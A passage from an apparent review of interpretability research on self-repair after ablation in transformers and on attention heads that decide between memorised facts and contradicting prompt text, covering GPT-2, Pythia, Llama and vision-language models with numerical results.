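To test how much of the head's behaviour these steps explain, they removed everything else from its output. They kept only what the head took from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and of that only the part that lowered the model's predictions of those same tokens. The reduced head still produced 76.9% of the original head's effect on the model's output probabilities.

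In the name task, the name movers predict "Mary", and the two negative heads attend to "Mary" and lower that prediction. Without the name movers, the prediction is weaker, so the negative heads suppress it less. McDougall and colleagues measured how much each later head's contribution to the margin changed after the ablation and added up the changes. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total, nearly all of it through copy suppression. The two heads can also compensate for each other. If head 10.7 is missing, the model keeps predicting the copied token strongly, and head 11.10 in the next layer suppresses it more.

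Copy suppression may affect the two sides of an override unequally, because it acts only on tokens that already occur in the text. In the France prompt, "Rome" occurs and "Paris" does not, so a head like 10.7 would suppress "Rome" but not "Paris". Removing a head that copies "Rome" would weaken this suppression, while removing a head that recalls "Paris" would not. Ablations would then show a smaller share of the copying head's direct effect than of the recalling head's. McDougall and colleagues did not test prompts with this kind of conflict, and they found weaker copy suppression in the Pythia models than in GPT-2.

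### Backup heads and iterative inference

Much of the remaining 61% of the response in the name task came from backup heads, which raise the right name's score. McDougall and colleagues found that when a name mover copies "Mary", a negative head attends to "Mary" more and a backup head attends to it less. Removing the name movers makes the backup heads attend to "Mary" more and copy it to the output. The researchers saw these relationships in the weights by multiplying a name mover's output matrix by the matrices that control where the later heads attend.

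It is less clear which signal the backup heads respond to. McDougall and colleagues took the name movers' output, as the later heads received it, and removed only the part that points towards the answer, "Mary", in the residual stream. Most backup heads hardly changed, so they must respond mainly to something else that the name movers write. McDougall and colleagues did not find out what it is.

Rushing and Nanda offer a broader explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis. It holds that each layer treats the residual stream as the current guess at the answer and reduces the remaining error, rather than completing a separate step for the next layer. Several heads may be able to move a name, and the first to receive the signal that a name should come next does so and marks the task as complete. If that head is missing, the signal stays in the residual stream and a later head acts on it.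 Self-repair would then be an expected result of how the model normally works.

Rushing and Nanda found some direct evidence for this. When they gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally receive, the backup heads began to move names. This shows that both groups can respond to the same input. It doesn't show that a mark of completion normally suppresses the backup heads, because replacing the residual stream also removes everything the layers in between had written.

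They also added a head's output to its own input and ran the head again. The direct effect of head 21.1 in GPT-2 medium fell, and it fell further when they added three or five times the output. They call such heads self-repressing and suggest that the output may carry a signal that the task is finished. But other heads became stronger when they received their own output, and some showed a mixture of both effects. The hypothesis doesn't predict how a given head will respond.

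The main evidence against the view that each layer simply corrects the current guess is that some tasks seem to have no later head that can repeat them. The tasks performed by previous-token heads and induction heads may be examples, though the evidence is anecdotal. The experiment with the "Mary" direction also seems to count against this view, because removing the guess should have been enough to bring in the backup heads. The result fits better with a separate signal that the task is complete, which these experiments did not isolate.

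### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad and colleagues argue that the later component always responds to the earlier one in a fixed proportion, and that an ablation only changes the size of the signal. They therefore reject the assumption behind talk of backup heads, that a component starts doing something new when another is missing.

The statements in their experiment came in pairs that differ in one fact, so that one is true and the other false. They call the one or two neurons that carry most of a model's verdict the core. Let a be a core neuron's activation on a statement and a′ its activation on the other member of the pair. The midpoint is m = (a + a′)/2. If a researcher sets the neuron to some value v, the dose is

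dose = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

The dose is +1 if the neuron keeps its own value and −1 if it gets the value from the opposite statement. At zero, the neuron's value is halfway between the two and no longer distinguishes true from false.

If the neuron's activation is 4 on a true statement and 0 on its false partner, setting it to zero gives a dose of 2(2 − 0)/(0 − 4) = −1, which reverses the signal the researcher meant to delete. If the activations are 6 and 2, the same zero ablation gives a dose of −2, which lies beyond both of the pair's natural values. Mean ablation has the same problem because an average that is neutral for one pair may not be neutral for another. When Ahmad and colleagues calculated the doses for mean ablation of two name movers in GPT-2 small, the typical dose was close to zero, but for one head 40% of the pairs had doses outside the range from −1 to +1.

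This could explain some of the variation that Rushing and Nanda found from token to token. A standard ablation perturbs the model by a different amount on each prompt, so a response in fixed proportion to the perturbation would look erratic to someone who assumed the amount was always the same. Ahmad and colleagues haven't tested this on ordinary text.

To measure what a later unit contributes, they replaced its activation with its value on the paired statement and recorded how far the margin for the right verdict fell. They repeated this at several doses of the core. The contribution followed the law

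contribution = own + gain × dose

where "own" is what the unit contributes when the core gives no information. A unit with a negative gain is a counterweight. One with a positive gain is a relay, which passes the core's signal on.

Suppose, for example, that a counterweight has an own contribution of 1 and a gain of −3. In the intact model the dose is 1, so it contributes 1 − 3 = −2 and works against the right verdict. At dose zero it contributes +1. Its gain is −3 in both states, but a researcher who compared only these two states would see it change from opposing the right verdict to supporting it, and might well call it a backup that had switched on. The table compares it with an invented dormant backup that does nothing until the core's signal is gone.

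| Dose of the core | Counterweight (own 1, gain −3) | Dormant backup |
|---|---|---|
| +1 (intact) | −2.0 | 0 |
| +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | +1.0 | +3 |
| −0.5 | +2.5 | +3 |
| −1 (reversed) | +4.0 | +3 |

Both rise by 3 between the intact model and dose zero, so only measurements at other doses can distinguish them. In an ordinary ablation study, researchers don't choose or record the doses.

The gain was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 later units. Ahmad and colleagues fitted the law at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then tested it at +0.5 and −0.5. It explained 65% to 91% of the variation at the new doses, depending on the model. They claim the law only for doses from −1 to +1, because the responses flatten outside that range.

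The test shows that the response is smooth, but not that it is exactly linear. A curve with a quadratic term predicted the extra doses with about a sixth of the straight line's squared error. Ahmad and colleagues report that the curvature is small and hardly changes their estimates of the gain, which seems fair. The test would probably have revealed a unit that stayed flat and then jumped, like the one in the table, but it might have missed one that came on gradually.

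They also found evidence of the gains in the weights. Without running the model, they compared the direction the core writes in with the directions each later unit responds to. Units with a closer match tended to have larger gains, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82. The match doesn't predict whether a gain is positive or negative, and it correlates with the unit's contribution in the intact model about as strongly as with the gain. Still, it supports the idea that the connection exists before anyone disturbs the model.

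Ahmad and colleagues ran an independent test on the name task in GPT-2 small, where earlier researchers had already chosen the heads. They varied the dose of two name movers in layer 9. Of the ten later heads in the published circuit that can respond, seven followed the law, all with negative gains. Head 10.7 had the largest gain in magnitude, at −0.89, and the next was −0.13. Two of the remaining heads barely responded. The last one, head 11.10, had a curved response, which became nearly straight once the researchers also controlled head 10.7.

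### Release or recruitment

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that what looks like recruitment, where a component takes on a job because another has failed, is really release, where existing opposition weakens. This is convincing for erasure neurons and copy suppression, because these components visibly work against the earlier signal in the intact model. When that signal shrinks, they can do less without any special response to damage.

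The case is weaker for the backup heads. A unit with a negative gain can still raise the right answer in the intact model. One attention unit that Ahmad and colleagues tested in Mistral-7B has an own contribution of 0.30 and a gain of −0.08, so it adds about 0.22 to the right verdict in the intact model and 0.30 at dose zero. It is a counterweight by their definition, but most researchers would describe it as a helpful component that helps slightly more when another is missing, which is also a reasonable description of a backup. The two sides disagree more about what to call such units than about what the model does.

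They disagree in substance about components that have no connection to the signal until it is gone. Ahmad and colleagues call this "genuine gating" and acknowledge that they have not ruled it out. They write that finding it would refute their more general conjecture that compensation is release. Their selection of units could also have missed it, because it excluded any backup that worked through words other than those for truth and falsity.

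The dose axis is also limited because it varies only what differs between the two members of a pair and preserves what they share. In the name task, the paired sentences have the two names exchanged, so at a dose of −1 the name movers still copy a name, but the wrong one. If backup heads respond to a general sign that some name has been copied, they would have little to respond to in this experiment. That possibility is worth taking seriously because McDougall and colleagues had found that backup heads respond mainly to something other than the answer.

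A rough comparison also suggests that the backup heads do more after a removal than their gains indicate. In GPT-2 small, the two negative heads make up about 70% of the summed sizes of the ten gains, but they made up only 39% of the response when McDougall and colleagues removed the name movers. This is weak evidence at most, because the experiments disturbed different sets of name movers and measured contributions differently.

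Gong and colleagues found that the backups respond gradually as more name movers disappear, which fits a fixed gain better than a switch. Their proof shows that a perfectly dormant backup could escape notice, but not that real models have any. For now, release explains the graded responses and the components that oppose the answer before anything is removed. Recruitment would explain heads that contribute nothing at first, but most of the evidence for such heads comes from comparing two states, which can't show whether a head responds gradually or switches on.

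Recent work on whole layers strengthens the case that opposition is normal in intact models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what different layers add to the residual stream on about 100,000 tokens. It used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites. In five of the seven model families studied, the similarity between neighbouring layers tended to be negative, typically around −0.2, which means each layer partly undid what the previous one added. Layers further apart generally did not do this.

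Patrawala and colleagues then changed the strength of one layer's output before the next layer received it. The next layer's opposition to that output grew almost in proportion to its strength. When they removed the output, what the next layer wrote pointed partly in the same direction as the missing vector, most clearly in the early layers. A fixed negative gain would give this pattern, with compensation when the output is removed and correction when it is strengthened. They caution that the model never normally enters the states produced by the extreme settings, and that the compensation may have some other cause.

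The next layer's correction is also selective. It tended to completely reverse some of the strongest parts of the earlier layer's output and to strengthen others by about half. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that a layer produces several candidate features and the next one cancels those that don't fit the context, though they haven't tested this directly.

But this mechanism can't be the general cause of self-repair. It is absent in GPT-2, the model family in which researchers have documented self-repair in most detail. It is also strongest in the first two thirds of a model's layers, but Rushing and Nanda found self-repair mainly for heads in the later layers.

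### Why training would produce this

McGrath and colleagues point out that robustness to ablation looks like a waste of parameters, because a model in normal use never loses a layer. Training with dropout would reward a model for having substitutes, but the model they studied was trained without dropout and still compensated, so dropout isn't necessary for compensation.

Dropout could still make compensation stronger. McDougall and colleagues found only weaker copy suppression in the Pythia models, which were trained without dropout. But GPT-2 also uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and vectors into logits, and the Pythia models don't, so either difference could be responsible. Patrawala and colleagues found that neighbouring layers don't correct each other in only two model families, GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi, and they tentatively connect this with the dropout in both designs.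 That suggests the opposite effect, but it is also weak evidence because it rests on only two families.

McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself may have an effect like dropout. If weight updates occasionally broke a component, a model that could work without that component would have an advantage. They also mention superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap, as another possible cause of the compensation.

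A simpler possibility is that training doesn't reward repair, and that repair is a side effect of behaviour that is useful for other reasons. Normalisation is the clearest case, because it would hide part of the effect of removing a head in any model whose components tend to agree, whatever the model had learned. Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that models were repairing themselves intentionally, but the finding about normalisation made them more cautious.

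McDougall and colleagues suggest three reasons why suppressing heads might form. First, the heads may prevent overconfidence, since raising the probability of a right answer from 99% to 99.9% reduces the training loss very little, while being that confident in a wrong answer increases it a lot. In GPT-2 small, most heads made the model more overconfident, and head 10.7 stood out for making it less so. Second, the heads may correct for earlier layers, which crudely raise the probability of any word that has already occurred. Third, they may offset a side effect of using one matrix for both input and output, which pushes a model towards repeating the current token. This can't be the full explanation, because suppressing heads also appear in models with two separate matrices. On any of these accounts, the heads would compensate for a missing name mover even though training never rewarded them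 for doing so.

The timing of these behaviours gives some further evidence that compensation comes from learning to predict text. Patrawala and colleagues examined saved versions of OLMo 7B from different points in its training. They found no consistent correction between neighbouring layers 5% of the way through, but it had begun to appear by 21% and then grew stronger. Ahmad and colleagues found their counterweights in the base versions of all four models, before any training to follow instructions. In Qwen2.5-7B, the units they highlight restored 22 to 27% of the lost verdict in the base version and only 9 to 10% in the instruction-tuned one, so later training may even reduce the share that compensation restores.

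Transformers can learn to handle damaged inputs without training on them, although such training helps. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained small transformers without MLP layers on intact number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8. The models still continued about half of the sequences correctly when 40% of the numbers were missing or wrong. After further training on damaged sequences, they reached the same accuracy with 90% of the numbers missing or wrong. Similarly, self-repair could arise without dropout, and dropout could strengthen it.

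The parallel has limits, and Garg and Beck treat the two problems as related but distinct. A sequence of 40 or more numbers repeats the same rule many times, so a model can work out the next number from the undamaged part. This redundancy is in the input and doesn't require any component to compensate for another. A more direct test would follow the components through training. McDougall and colleagues propose checking whether suppressing heads form at the same time as the heads that copy, as they should if suppressing heads serve to limit crude copying.

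## Evidence that memory recall and context following compete

The best evidence that memory recall and context following compete comes from experiments in which researchers change a few attention heads and the model switches between the answer it remembers and the one in the context. Small effects are hard to interpret because later components tend to compensate for losses, but if removing some heads still changes most of the answers, the model probably depended on those heads. If the new answers are mostly the ones the other process would give, the change probably weakened one of two rivals, since general damage should produce errors of all kinds.

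### Turning one head up or down

Yu and colleagues predicted that if memory recall competes with the prompt, it should do better on facts that appeared more often in training. They tested this on the Pythia models, whose training text is public, by counting how often each country and city occurs in it. The models gave a country's real capital more often when the country was more common in the text. They were also less likely to repeat a false capital if it was a well-known city such as Beijing. The first result matches the prediction, but a single process that tracks how believable a statement is could produce both. Fouilhé and colleagues found a clear effect of the country's frequency in only 17 of 31 models, and none in Qwen3-32B, the largest they tested.

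The experiments on heads are more direct. Yu and colleagues took 100 prompts that Pythia-1.4B had answered from the context and 100 that it had answered from memory. A few of the model's 384 heads consistently favoured either the context answer or the memory answer in their direct contributions to the margin. The researchers then multiplied the output of one such head at a time by a number α. Setting α to 1 leaves the head intact, 0 removes its output, and a negative value reverses its contribution. They used the 200 prompts to choose the best head and α, then applied both to all 62,992 prompts.

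Setting α to −0.7 for a memory head in layer 15 was the most effective change. It raised the share of answers that followed the prompt from 26% to 86.2% and cut the share of memorised answers from 43% to 4%. The rise is larger than the fall, so about a third of the rise must have come from prompts on which the model had at first given neither capital.

This is a striking amount of control for one head, but the experiment isn't an ablation. At −0.7, the head pushes the model away from the memorised answer with 70% of its normal strength, which may overwhelm compensation that would have hidden the effect of simply removing the head. The experiment therefore shows that this head's output can decide the answer, but not how much the intact model relies on it.

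The other changes had much smaller effects. Turning the same head up raised memorised answers to only 50%. Turning up a context head in layer 19 raised context answers by 12 percentage points and lowered memorised ones by about 20. Yu and colleagues suggest that changing attention heads may not be enough to strengthen recall, because much factual knowledge seems to be stored in MLP layers.

The best support for a separate recall process is that after the researchers reversed the memory head, the model followed the prompt about equally often for rare and common countries. We would expect this if frequent exposure strengthens recall and recall reaches the output through this head. When they turned up the context head instead, the effect of frequency remained, and the model still tended not to repeat well-known false capitals.

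The memory head seems specific to geography rather than to memory in general. Yu and colleagues decomposed its weights and found that many of the directions it writes to most strongly promote place names. The same setting also failed on other kinds of facts.

### Heads that hold back the prompt's answer

Ortu and colleagues used a wider range of facts. They built 10,000 "Redefine" prompts from facts that GPT-2 small completes correctly when there is no false statement in the prompt, so the memorised answer was always available. The model still ranked the prompt's false answer above the memorised one on 96% of them.

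They then followed the logits of both answers through the model. In the iPhone example, the early layers hold information about "Apple" mainly at the position of "iPhone", and information about "Google" at the position of "Google" itself. Later attention layers move both to the last token, where both logits grow from below 1 to around 15. The logit for "Google" starts to rise above the logit for "Apple" after the fifth layer. Fouilhé and colleagues made a similar measurement on capitals in all 31 of their models, and found that the two answers separated decisively only in the second half of the network.

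These measurements support the rival account's first requirement, that the model raises both answers on the same prompt. They also show that the two answers start from different places. But as Ortu and colleagues acknowledge, reading a logit from the middle of a model can be misleading, especially in early layers.

Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, the three name movers from the Mary-and-John task, are among the heads that most strongly favour the prompt's answer. So context following in GPT-2 small relies partly on heads known to have backups, and removing only these three might change little.

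On the other side, heads 10.7 and 11.10 account for 33% and 37% of the attention heads' total opposition to the prompt's answer. Removing both lowered the share of memorised answers from 4.13% to 0.65%. It made sense to remove them together, because 11.10 partly compensates for the loss of 10.7. Ortu and colleagues also strengthened the two heads by multiplying the attention each gives to "Google" by five. The memorised answer then beat the prompt's answer on about 50% of prompts. In Pythia-6.9B, the same change to three heads raised that figure from 30% to about 50%.

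"Memory heads" would be a misleading name for these two heads, because they suppress the prompt's answer rather than recall the memorised one. They attend to "Google", not to "iPhone", and each lowers the logit of "Google" by about 1.1, more than any other head in the model. They add less to "Apple" than is average for their layers. They perform the same copy suppression on ordinary text.

If the logit of "Google" falls far enough, "Apple" will overtake it however weakly the model recalls "Apple". The rise to 50% is therefore evidence that the model suppresses copying, but only indirect evidence of a recall process. The logit of "Apple" also grows through the layers in a way the two heads don't explain, which is better evidence of recall.

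### Pruning memory heads and context heads

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, made the most systematic attempt to separate the two kinds of head. They again asked about capitals, kept only the questions the model could answer from memory, and put a false statement before each one.

They first looked for the routes that the two answers take in GPT-2 XL. They stopped the last token from attending to one part of the prompt at a time, over several neighbouring layers. On prompts that the model answered from memory, blocking the false capital made the memorised answer more probable, while blocking the country's name in the false statement made it less probable. This is consistent with the memorised answer coming from the country's name and the other answer coming from the false capital.

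When the prompt contained both a true and a false statement about the capital, GPT-2 XL gave the true one 97.6% of the time. It did so by copying the capital from the prompt instead of recalling it from the country's name. Copying alone can't explain this result, since both capitals were there to copy. Memory must somehow have influenced which one the model copied, and that is hard to describe as a contest between recall and copying.

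To find the heads responsible, Jin and colleagues used path patching. For context heads, it has three steps:

1. Run the model on the original prompt, such as the one that places the capital of France in Rome, and record the output of every head.
2. Run it on a copy of the prompt in which a meaningless token replaces "Rome", and record the outputs again.
3. Run the original prompt once more with every head frozen at its output from step 1, except for one head, which gets its output from step 2.

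The head's importance is then

importance = margin in step 1 − margin in step 3

If the margin for "Rome" over "Paris" falls from 2.0 to 0.8, the head scores 1.2. A negative score means the head was reducing the margin for "Rome". For memory heads, the meaningless token replaces "France" in both places, and the score measures the margin for "Paris" over "Rome". Because the other heads are frozen, backup heads cannot compensate and hide the contribution of the head under test, so this way of finding heads avoids much of the problem with ordinary ablation.

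The second stage is an ordinary ablation. To make a model rely on memory, Jin and colleagues zeroed the heads with the lowest memory scores, which oppose the memorised answer. To make it rely on context, they zeroed those with the lowest context scores. They usually removed about 5% of all heads, or 60 of the 1,200 in GPT-2 XL. They chose the heads using only data on capitals, then tested the pruned models on other relations too. The table gives averages over eight models of 1.3 to 13 billion parameters. The figures for relations other than capitals are calculated from the results for each model.

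| Question | Memory use, intact | Memory use, pruned for memory | Context use, intact | Context use, pruned for context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a country | 49.7% | 93.7% | 50.3% | 88.8% |
| Official language | 27% | 71% | 73% | 87% |
| Country of a city | 37% | 55% | 62% | 88% |
| Continent of a country | 28% | 55% | 72% | 79% |

On capitals, the pruned models mostly switched to the rival answer instead of giving neither. After pruning to favour memory, GPT-2 XL gave the memorised capital 97.9% of the time, the prompt's capital 0.6% of the time, and something else the remaining 1.5%. The choice of heads also mattered. When Jin and colleagues picked heads with a cruder gradient-based method, average memory use on capitals rose only to about 72%.

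Removing many heads at once also leaves fewer to act as backups. This makes the result more convincing than that of a single-head ablation, but less informative about what any one head does.

The switch from the prompt's answer to the memorised one was less complete for some other relations. On continents, pruning LLaMA2-13B to favour memory reduced how often it gave the prompt's answer from 93.3% to 45.4%, but the memorised answer rose only from 5.6% to 11.9%. The pruned model gave neither answer on more than 40% of the prompts. Here the pruning damaged context following without revealing a strong memory that context following had suppressed. Zero ablation may also account for some of this damage.

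### Longer passages and newer models

The prompts described so far contain one short false sentence. In *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025) instead used real search questions with Wikipedia passages in which a wrong name or number replaces the answer. In one passage, Jacques Cousteau is the writer of "Knockin' on Heaven's Door". They tested instruction-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B.

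Their method traces an answer backwards through the network and gives each head a share of the credit for it. They compared each head's credit when the model took the wrong answer from a passage with its credit when the model answered correctly without any passage. They called the 100 heads whose credit was most skewed towards the first case "in-context heads", and the 100 most skewed towards the second "parametric heads". These correspond to context heads and memory heads.

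They then set context heads to zero while the model read the altered passages. The table gives recall, the share of the true answer's words that appear in the model's reply. The last column gives the intact model's recall with no passage, a reasonable estimate of how much it can answer from memory.

| Model | Intact | 20 context heads removed | 60 removed | 100 removed | Intact, no passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
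| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.5% | 24.1% | 35.1% | 16.9% | 51.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 12.0% | 35.6% | 37.6% | 45.9% | 46.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 13.3% | 27.7% | 20.3% | 9.2% | 44.6% |

Mistral provides the clearest evidence of competition. With 100 of its context heads removed, it gave the true answer almost as often as it did without a misleading passage. The memory was evidently intact, and the context heads had been keeping it from the output. In Gemma, removing heads made memorised answers more common at first, but after 100 had been removed, these answers were rarer than in the intact model.

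Removing memory heads had a smaller effect in the expected direction. Agreement with the altered passage rose from 67–69% to a peak of 74–76%. Agreement had less room to rise because the models already followed the passage most of the time.

The second requirement of the rival account is that weakening one process leaves the other mostly unchanged. This held in only one direction. Removing memory heads hardly affected the models' ability to read an answer from a passage, but removing context heads made them noticeably worse at answering from memory when there was no passage. Kahardipraja and colleagues explain this by dividing the context heads into two groups. "Retrieval heads" copy words from the passage, while "task heads" interpret the question, which a model needs to do wherever the answer comes from. This could also explain the fall in Llama and Gemma, if the largest removals took out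 too many task heads.

Kahardipraja and colleagues also tested the heads without removing any. They recorded the outputs of 50 memory heads while a model read the start of a sentence about one person, then inserted those outputs while the model processed a question about someone else. With outputs from a sentence about the computer scientist John Backus, Llama gave "computer scientist" as the occupation of the actress Helena Bonham Carter. Across the three models, recall of the first person's details was 35% to 44%, compared with 7% to 13% when the outputs came from random heads. They also hid a poem's title in a biography and forced retrieval heads to attend to it. The models then reproduced the title with a recall of 87% to 97%, compared with 4% to 16% for random heads.

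These tests are useful because they don't depend on how a model reacts to losing components. They show that the memory heads can carry a fact about a person and that the retrieval heads can copy whatever they attend to, so the two groups have different functions. But the researchers amplified the inserted outputs and greatly exaggerated the attention, so the results don't measure how strongly either group acts in normal use. Kahardipraja and colleagues add that their method may have missed redundant heads.

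*On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) also reports differences between the parts of a model that are active when it answers from memory and when it answers from a passage. A small set of attention heads in the second group indicates which part of the passage the answer came from, and this information can help steer a model towards the passage.

### Blue strawberries

Memory can also conflict with an image. Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, tested five vision-language models, which take an image and a text prompt together. They showed the models everyday objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry, and asked either what colour the object was in the image or what colour it usually is. The second question calls for memory, but the models often gave the colour in the image. Their accuracy on that question was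 92% to 96% with normal images and 18% to 56% with recoloured ones.

Lietzow and colleagues kept the images on which a model answered both questions correctly, between 73 and 212 per model. They ran each image once with each question and swapped the output of one head at a time between the two runs. They classed a head as promoting if its output strongly moved the answer towards the run it came from, and as suppressing if it moved the answer the other way. Together, the two groups made up 2.5% to 4.8% of all heads.

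The main experiment set only the promoting heads to zero, about 1.6% to 3.8% of all heads. This flipped 68% to 96% of the answers that came from memory, but only 0.8% to 7.5% of those that came from the image. Removing the suppressing heads had much weaker effects. Lietzow and colleagues conclude that the model follows the image by default and needs a small set of heads to answer from memory instead.

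The asymmetry is large and appears in all five models, but the method of choosing heads favours it. Only the question changed between the two runs, not the image, so the swap picks out heads that carry the difference between "here" and "usually". A model that loses this information may behave as if the question were about the image. In that case, the heads would be part of reading the question, not of recalling that strawberries are red. This interpretation is supported by the fact that most of the chosen heads strongly affected the answer without writing the name of a colour themselves.

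Lietzow and colleagues recognise the problem and ran a second version that kept the question fixed and compared a normal image with a recoloured one. This comparison picks out heads that carry the image's colour. The table shows the percentage of answers that flipped when they removed the promoting heads in each selection.

| Model | Heads chosen by question: memory answers | Heads chosen by question: image answers | Heads chosen by image: memory answers | Heads chosen by image: image answers |
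|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL 3B | 84.9 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 40.6 |
| Qwen-VL 7B | 68.4 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 9.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 75.0 | 7.5 | 3.8 | 32.1 |
| PaliGemma 3B | 95.9 | 0.8 | 35.7 | 17.4 |
| PaliGemma 10B | 88.7 | 1.7 | 25.7 | 1.8 |

The Qwen and LLaVA models come closest to what the rival account requires. Removing the first set of heads mostly changes memory answers, and removing the second mostly changes image answers. This is stronger evidence than the headline asymmetry, because a general weakness of memory answers can't explain effects in both directions. The PaliGemma models don't show the pattern, since heads chosen for carrying the image's colour mattered more for memory answers. The two sets also overlap, with 61% of the heads in the second appearing in the first across all five models.

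The size of the asymmetry may also depend on how close the decisions were. The models often failed the memory question, so their correct memory answers may have won by small margins and been easy to flip. Counting flips can't rule this out.

Lietzow and colleagues also tested how much of the result single heads could explain, and the models differed greatly. Of the answers that flipped in Qwen-VL 7B when all 21 promoting heads were removed, 85.5% did not flip when any one of those heads was removed alone. In PaliGemma 3B, the figure was 35.3%, and removing just one head flipped 58.7% of the memory answers. The most effective single head they report for Qwen-VL 7B flipped 9.4%. Removing heads one at a time would therefore reveal an obvious memory head in PaliGemma 3B and very little in Qwen-VL 7B, although removing the whole group has a large effect in both.

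This count doesn't separate redundancy from self-repair. Removing single heads still reduced the memory answer's lead by 0.2 to 1.7 logits, but the researchers don't compare these losses with the heads' direct effects.

The result extends beyond colours. Lietzow and colleagues repeated the analysis on 42 unusual images, such as a snowplough clearing sand, and found most of the same promoting heads. Removing the newly selected heads flipped 38% to 59% of the memory answers and 4% to 14% of the image answers. However, each model had only 17 to 33 usable images, and in LLaVA-NeXT the difference could be due to chance.

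### Facts against statements, habits against instructions

Nearly all of these experiments test a memorised fact against a contradictory statement in the prompt or an altered image. The memorised answer is a capital, a company or a colour, and the competing answer is another word of the same kind, supplied by the statement or image. Few test a habit against an instruction, as Memo Trap does by asking for a proverb with an unfamiliar ending.

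As a comparison for their pruning method, Jin and colleagues told the models to answer from internal memory and ignore the given context. The instruction backfired. On capitals, average memory use fell from 50% to about 21%, and in LLaMA2-13B it fell from 60.6% to 0.4%. Pruning heads was far more effective at getting these models to give memorised answers. The researchers didn't look for the heads that process the instruction, so we don't know why it had the opposite effect. Further training also has no consistent effect on the balance between memory and context. Fouilhé and colleagues found that the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models gave memorised answers 13 percentage points less often than their base versions, averaged over six relations, while the Ministral-3 Instruct models gave them 21 points more often.

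The question about what colour a strawberry "usually" is comes closest to an instruction that determines which source to use. But it requires the model to answer from memory when the image suggests a different answer, whereas Memo Trap requires the model to set memory aside. Recalling a proverb also differs from recalling a capital. The proverb's last word follows from the exact words before it, and there is no subject like "France" from which a head could retrieve the answer. The heads that these studies identified may therefore play little part when a model completes "Absence makes the heart grow" with "fonder". None of the five head-removal or head-scaling studies tested them on such a prompt.

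## Heads that change sides and interventions that cancel out

Researchers usually identify memory heads and context heads on one kind of prompt, such as false statements about capitals. If the labels describe what these heads do in general, they should keep their roles when the wording, the topic or the model changes. Removing several heads with the same role should also have a larger effect than removing one. Later studies found that both expectations often failed.

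### Repeating the "Redefine" experiments

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated Ortu and colleagues' experiments and confirmed their main findings in GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B. Attention layers again affected the margin more than MLP layers did, and a few heads accounted for most of the opposition to the prompt's answer.

But they also found that the models hadn't learned all of the facts, contrary to what Ortu and colleagues had stated. Without the false statement, GPT-2 small ranked the true answer first on only 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts, and Pythia-6.9B on 9,137 of its 10,000. So on nearly half of the GPT-2 prompts, a false answer doesn't show that the prompt overrode a fact the model had learned.

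The main result held when Dotsinski and colleagues used only prompts that GPT-2 small completed correctly without the false statement. On these 6,098 prompts, multiplying by five the attention that heads 10.7 and 11.10 give to the false answer raised the share of memorised answers from 5% to 46%, compared with the original rise from 4% to about 50%.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the same methods found much less specialisation. One head strongly favoured the prompt's answer, while support for the memorised answer was spread over many heads. Switching off the strong head, or boosting the two heads that most favoured the memorised answer, raised the share of memorised answers only from 15% to 22%. The function may be spread across more heads in Llama, or reading logits from inside the model may miss the heads that matter. Self-repair could also have hidden part of the effect of switching off the strong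 head, but the researchers didn't test for it.

Rewording the prompt had as much effect as changing the heads. When the second sentence became a question ("What company developed iPhone? Answer:"), GPT-2 small gave the memorised answer on 49.8% of prompts with its heads intact. Boosting the two heads as well raised this to 94%, but that figure leaves out prompts on which the model gave neither answer. Over all 4,329 prompts, answers copied from the prompt fell from 2,171 to 175, while memorised answers rose only from 2,158 to 2,751. So when the intervention stopped the model from copying, it usually gave a third answer rather than the memorised one.

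Boosting the two heads made the memorised answer the more common one in only three topics: cars, computers, and internet and telecoms. Cars and computers make up over half of the original prompts. Product names in these two topics often include the maker, as in "Honda Aviator" or "Microsoft Office 2007", so the model can copy the true answer from the name without recalling anything.

Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, measured how much this matters. The true answer appeared inside the subject's name in 62% of the GPT-2 prompts. With the two heads' attention multiplied by ten, GPT-2 small gave the true answer on 71% of those prompts but only 23% of the others. More than four fifths of its true answers came from prompts that contained them, so this is weak evidence of memory overriding context. Pythia-6.9B depended less on such hints. On prompts without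 them, its share of true answers rose from about 30% to 40%.

### Suppressing falsehoods or suppressing copying

Heads 10.7 and 11.10 could suppress the prompt's answer because it is false or because it already occurs in the text. If they suppress it because it is false, they would have to use facts stored in the model, which would be some reason to count them as part of memory recall.

To find out, Campregher and colleagues replaced the false answer in each prompt with the true one, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by", and boosted the same heads again. This should make the model less likely to repeat "Apple" if the heads suppress copying, but should have no effect if they suppress only falsehoods.

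The heads suppressed true statements as well. GPT-2 small gave the true answer less than 90% of the time when the researchers multiplied the heads' attention by five, and less than 70% of the time when they multiplied it by ten. Pythia-6.9B also fell below 70% at a multiplier of ten, and its wrong continuations were mostly "the" or "also".

This result fits McDougall and colleagues' finding that head 10.7 suppresses copying on ordinary text. It rules out the idea that the heads act only on false answers and removes the main reason for assigning them to memory recall. But it doesn't show that they suppress true and false answers equally. Memory also supports a true answer, so a true answer can survive more suppression, and counting outputs can't separate memory's support from the heads' suppression. The test also boosted the heads far beyond their normal strength.

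### Heads whose role depends on the prompt

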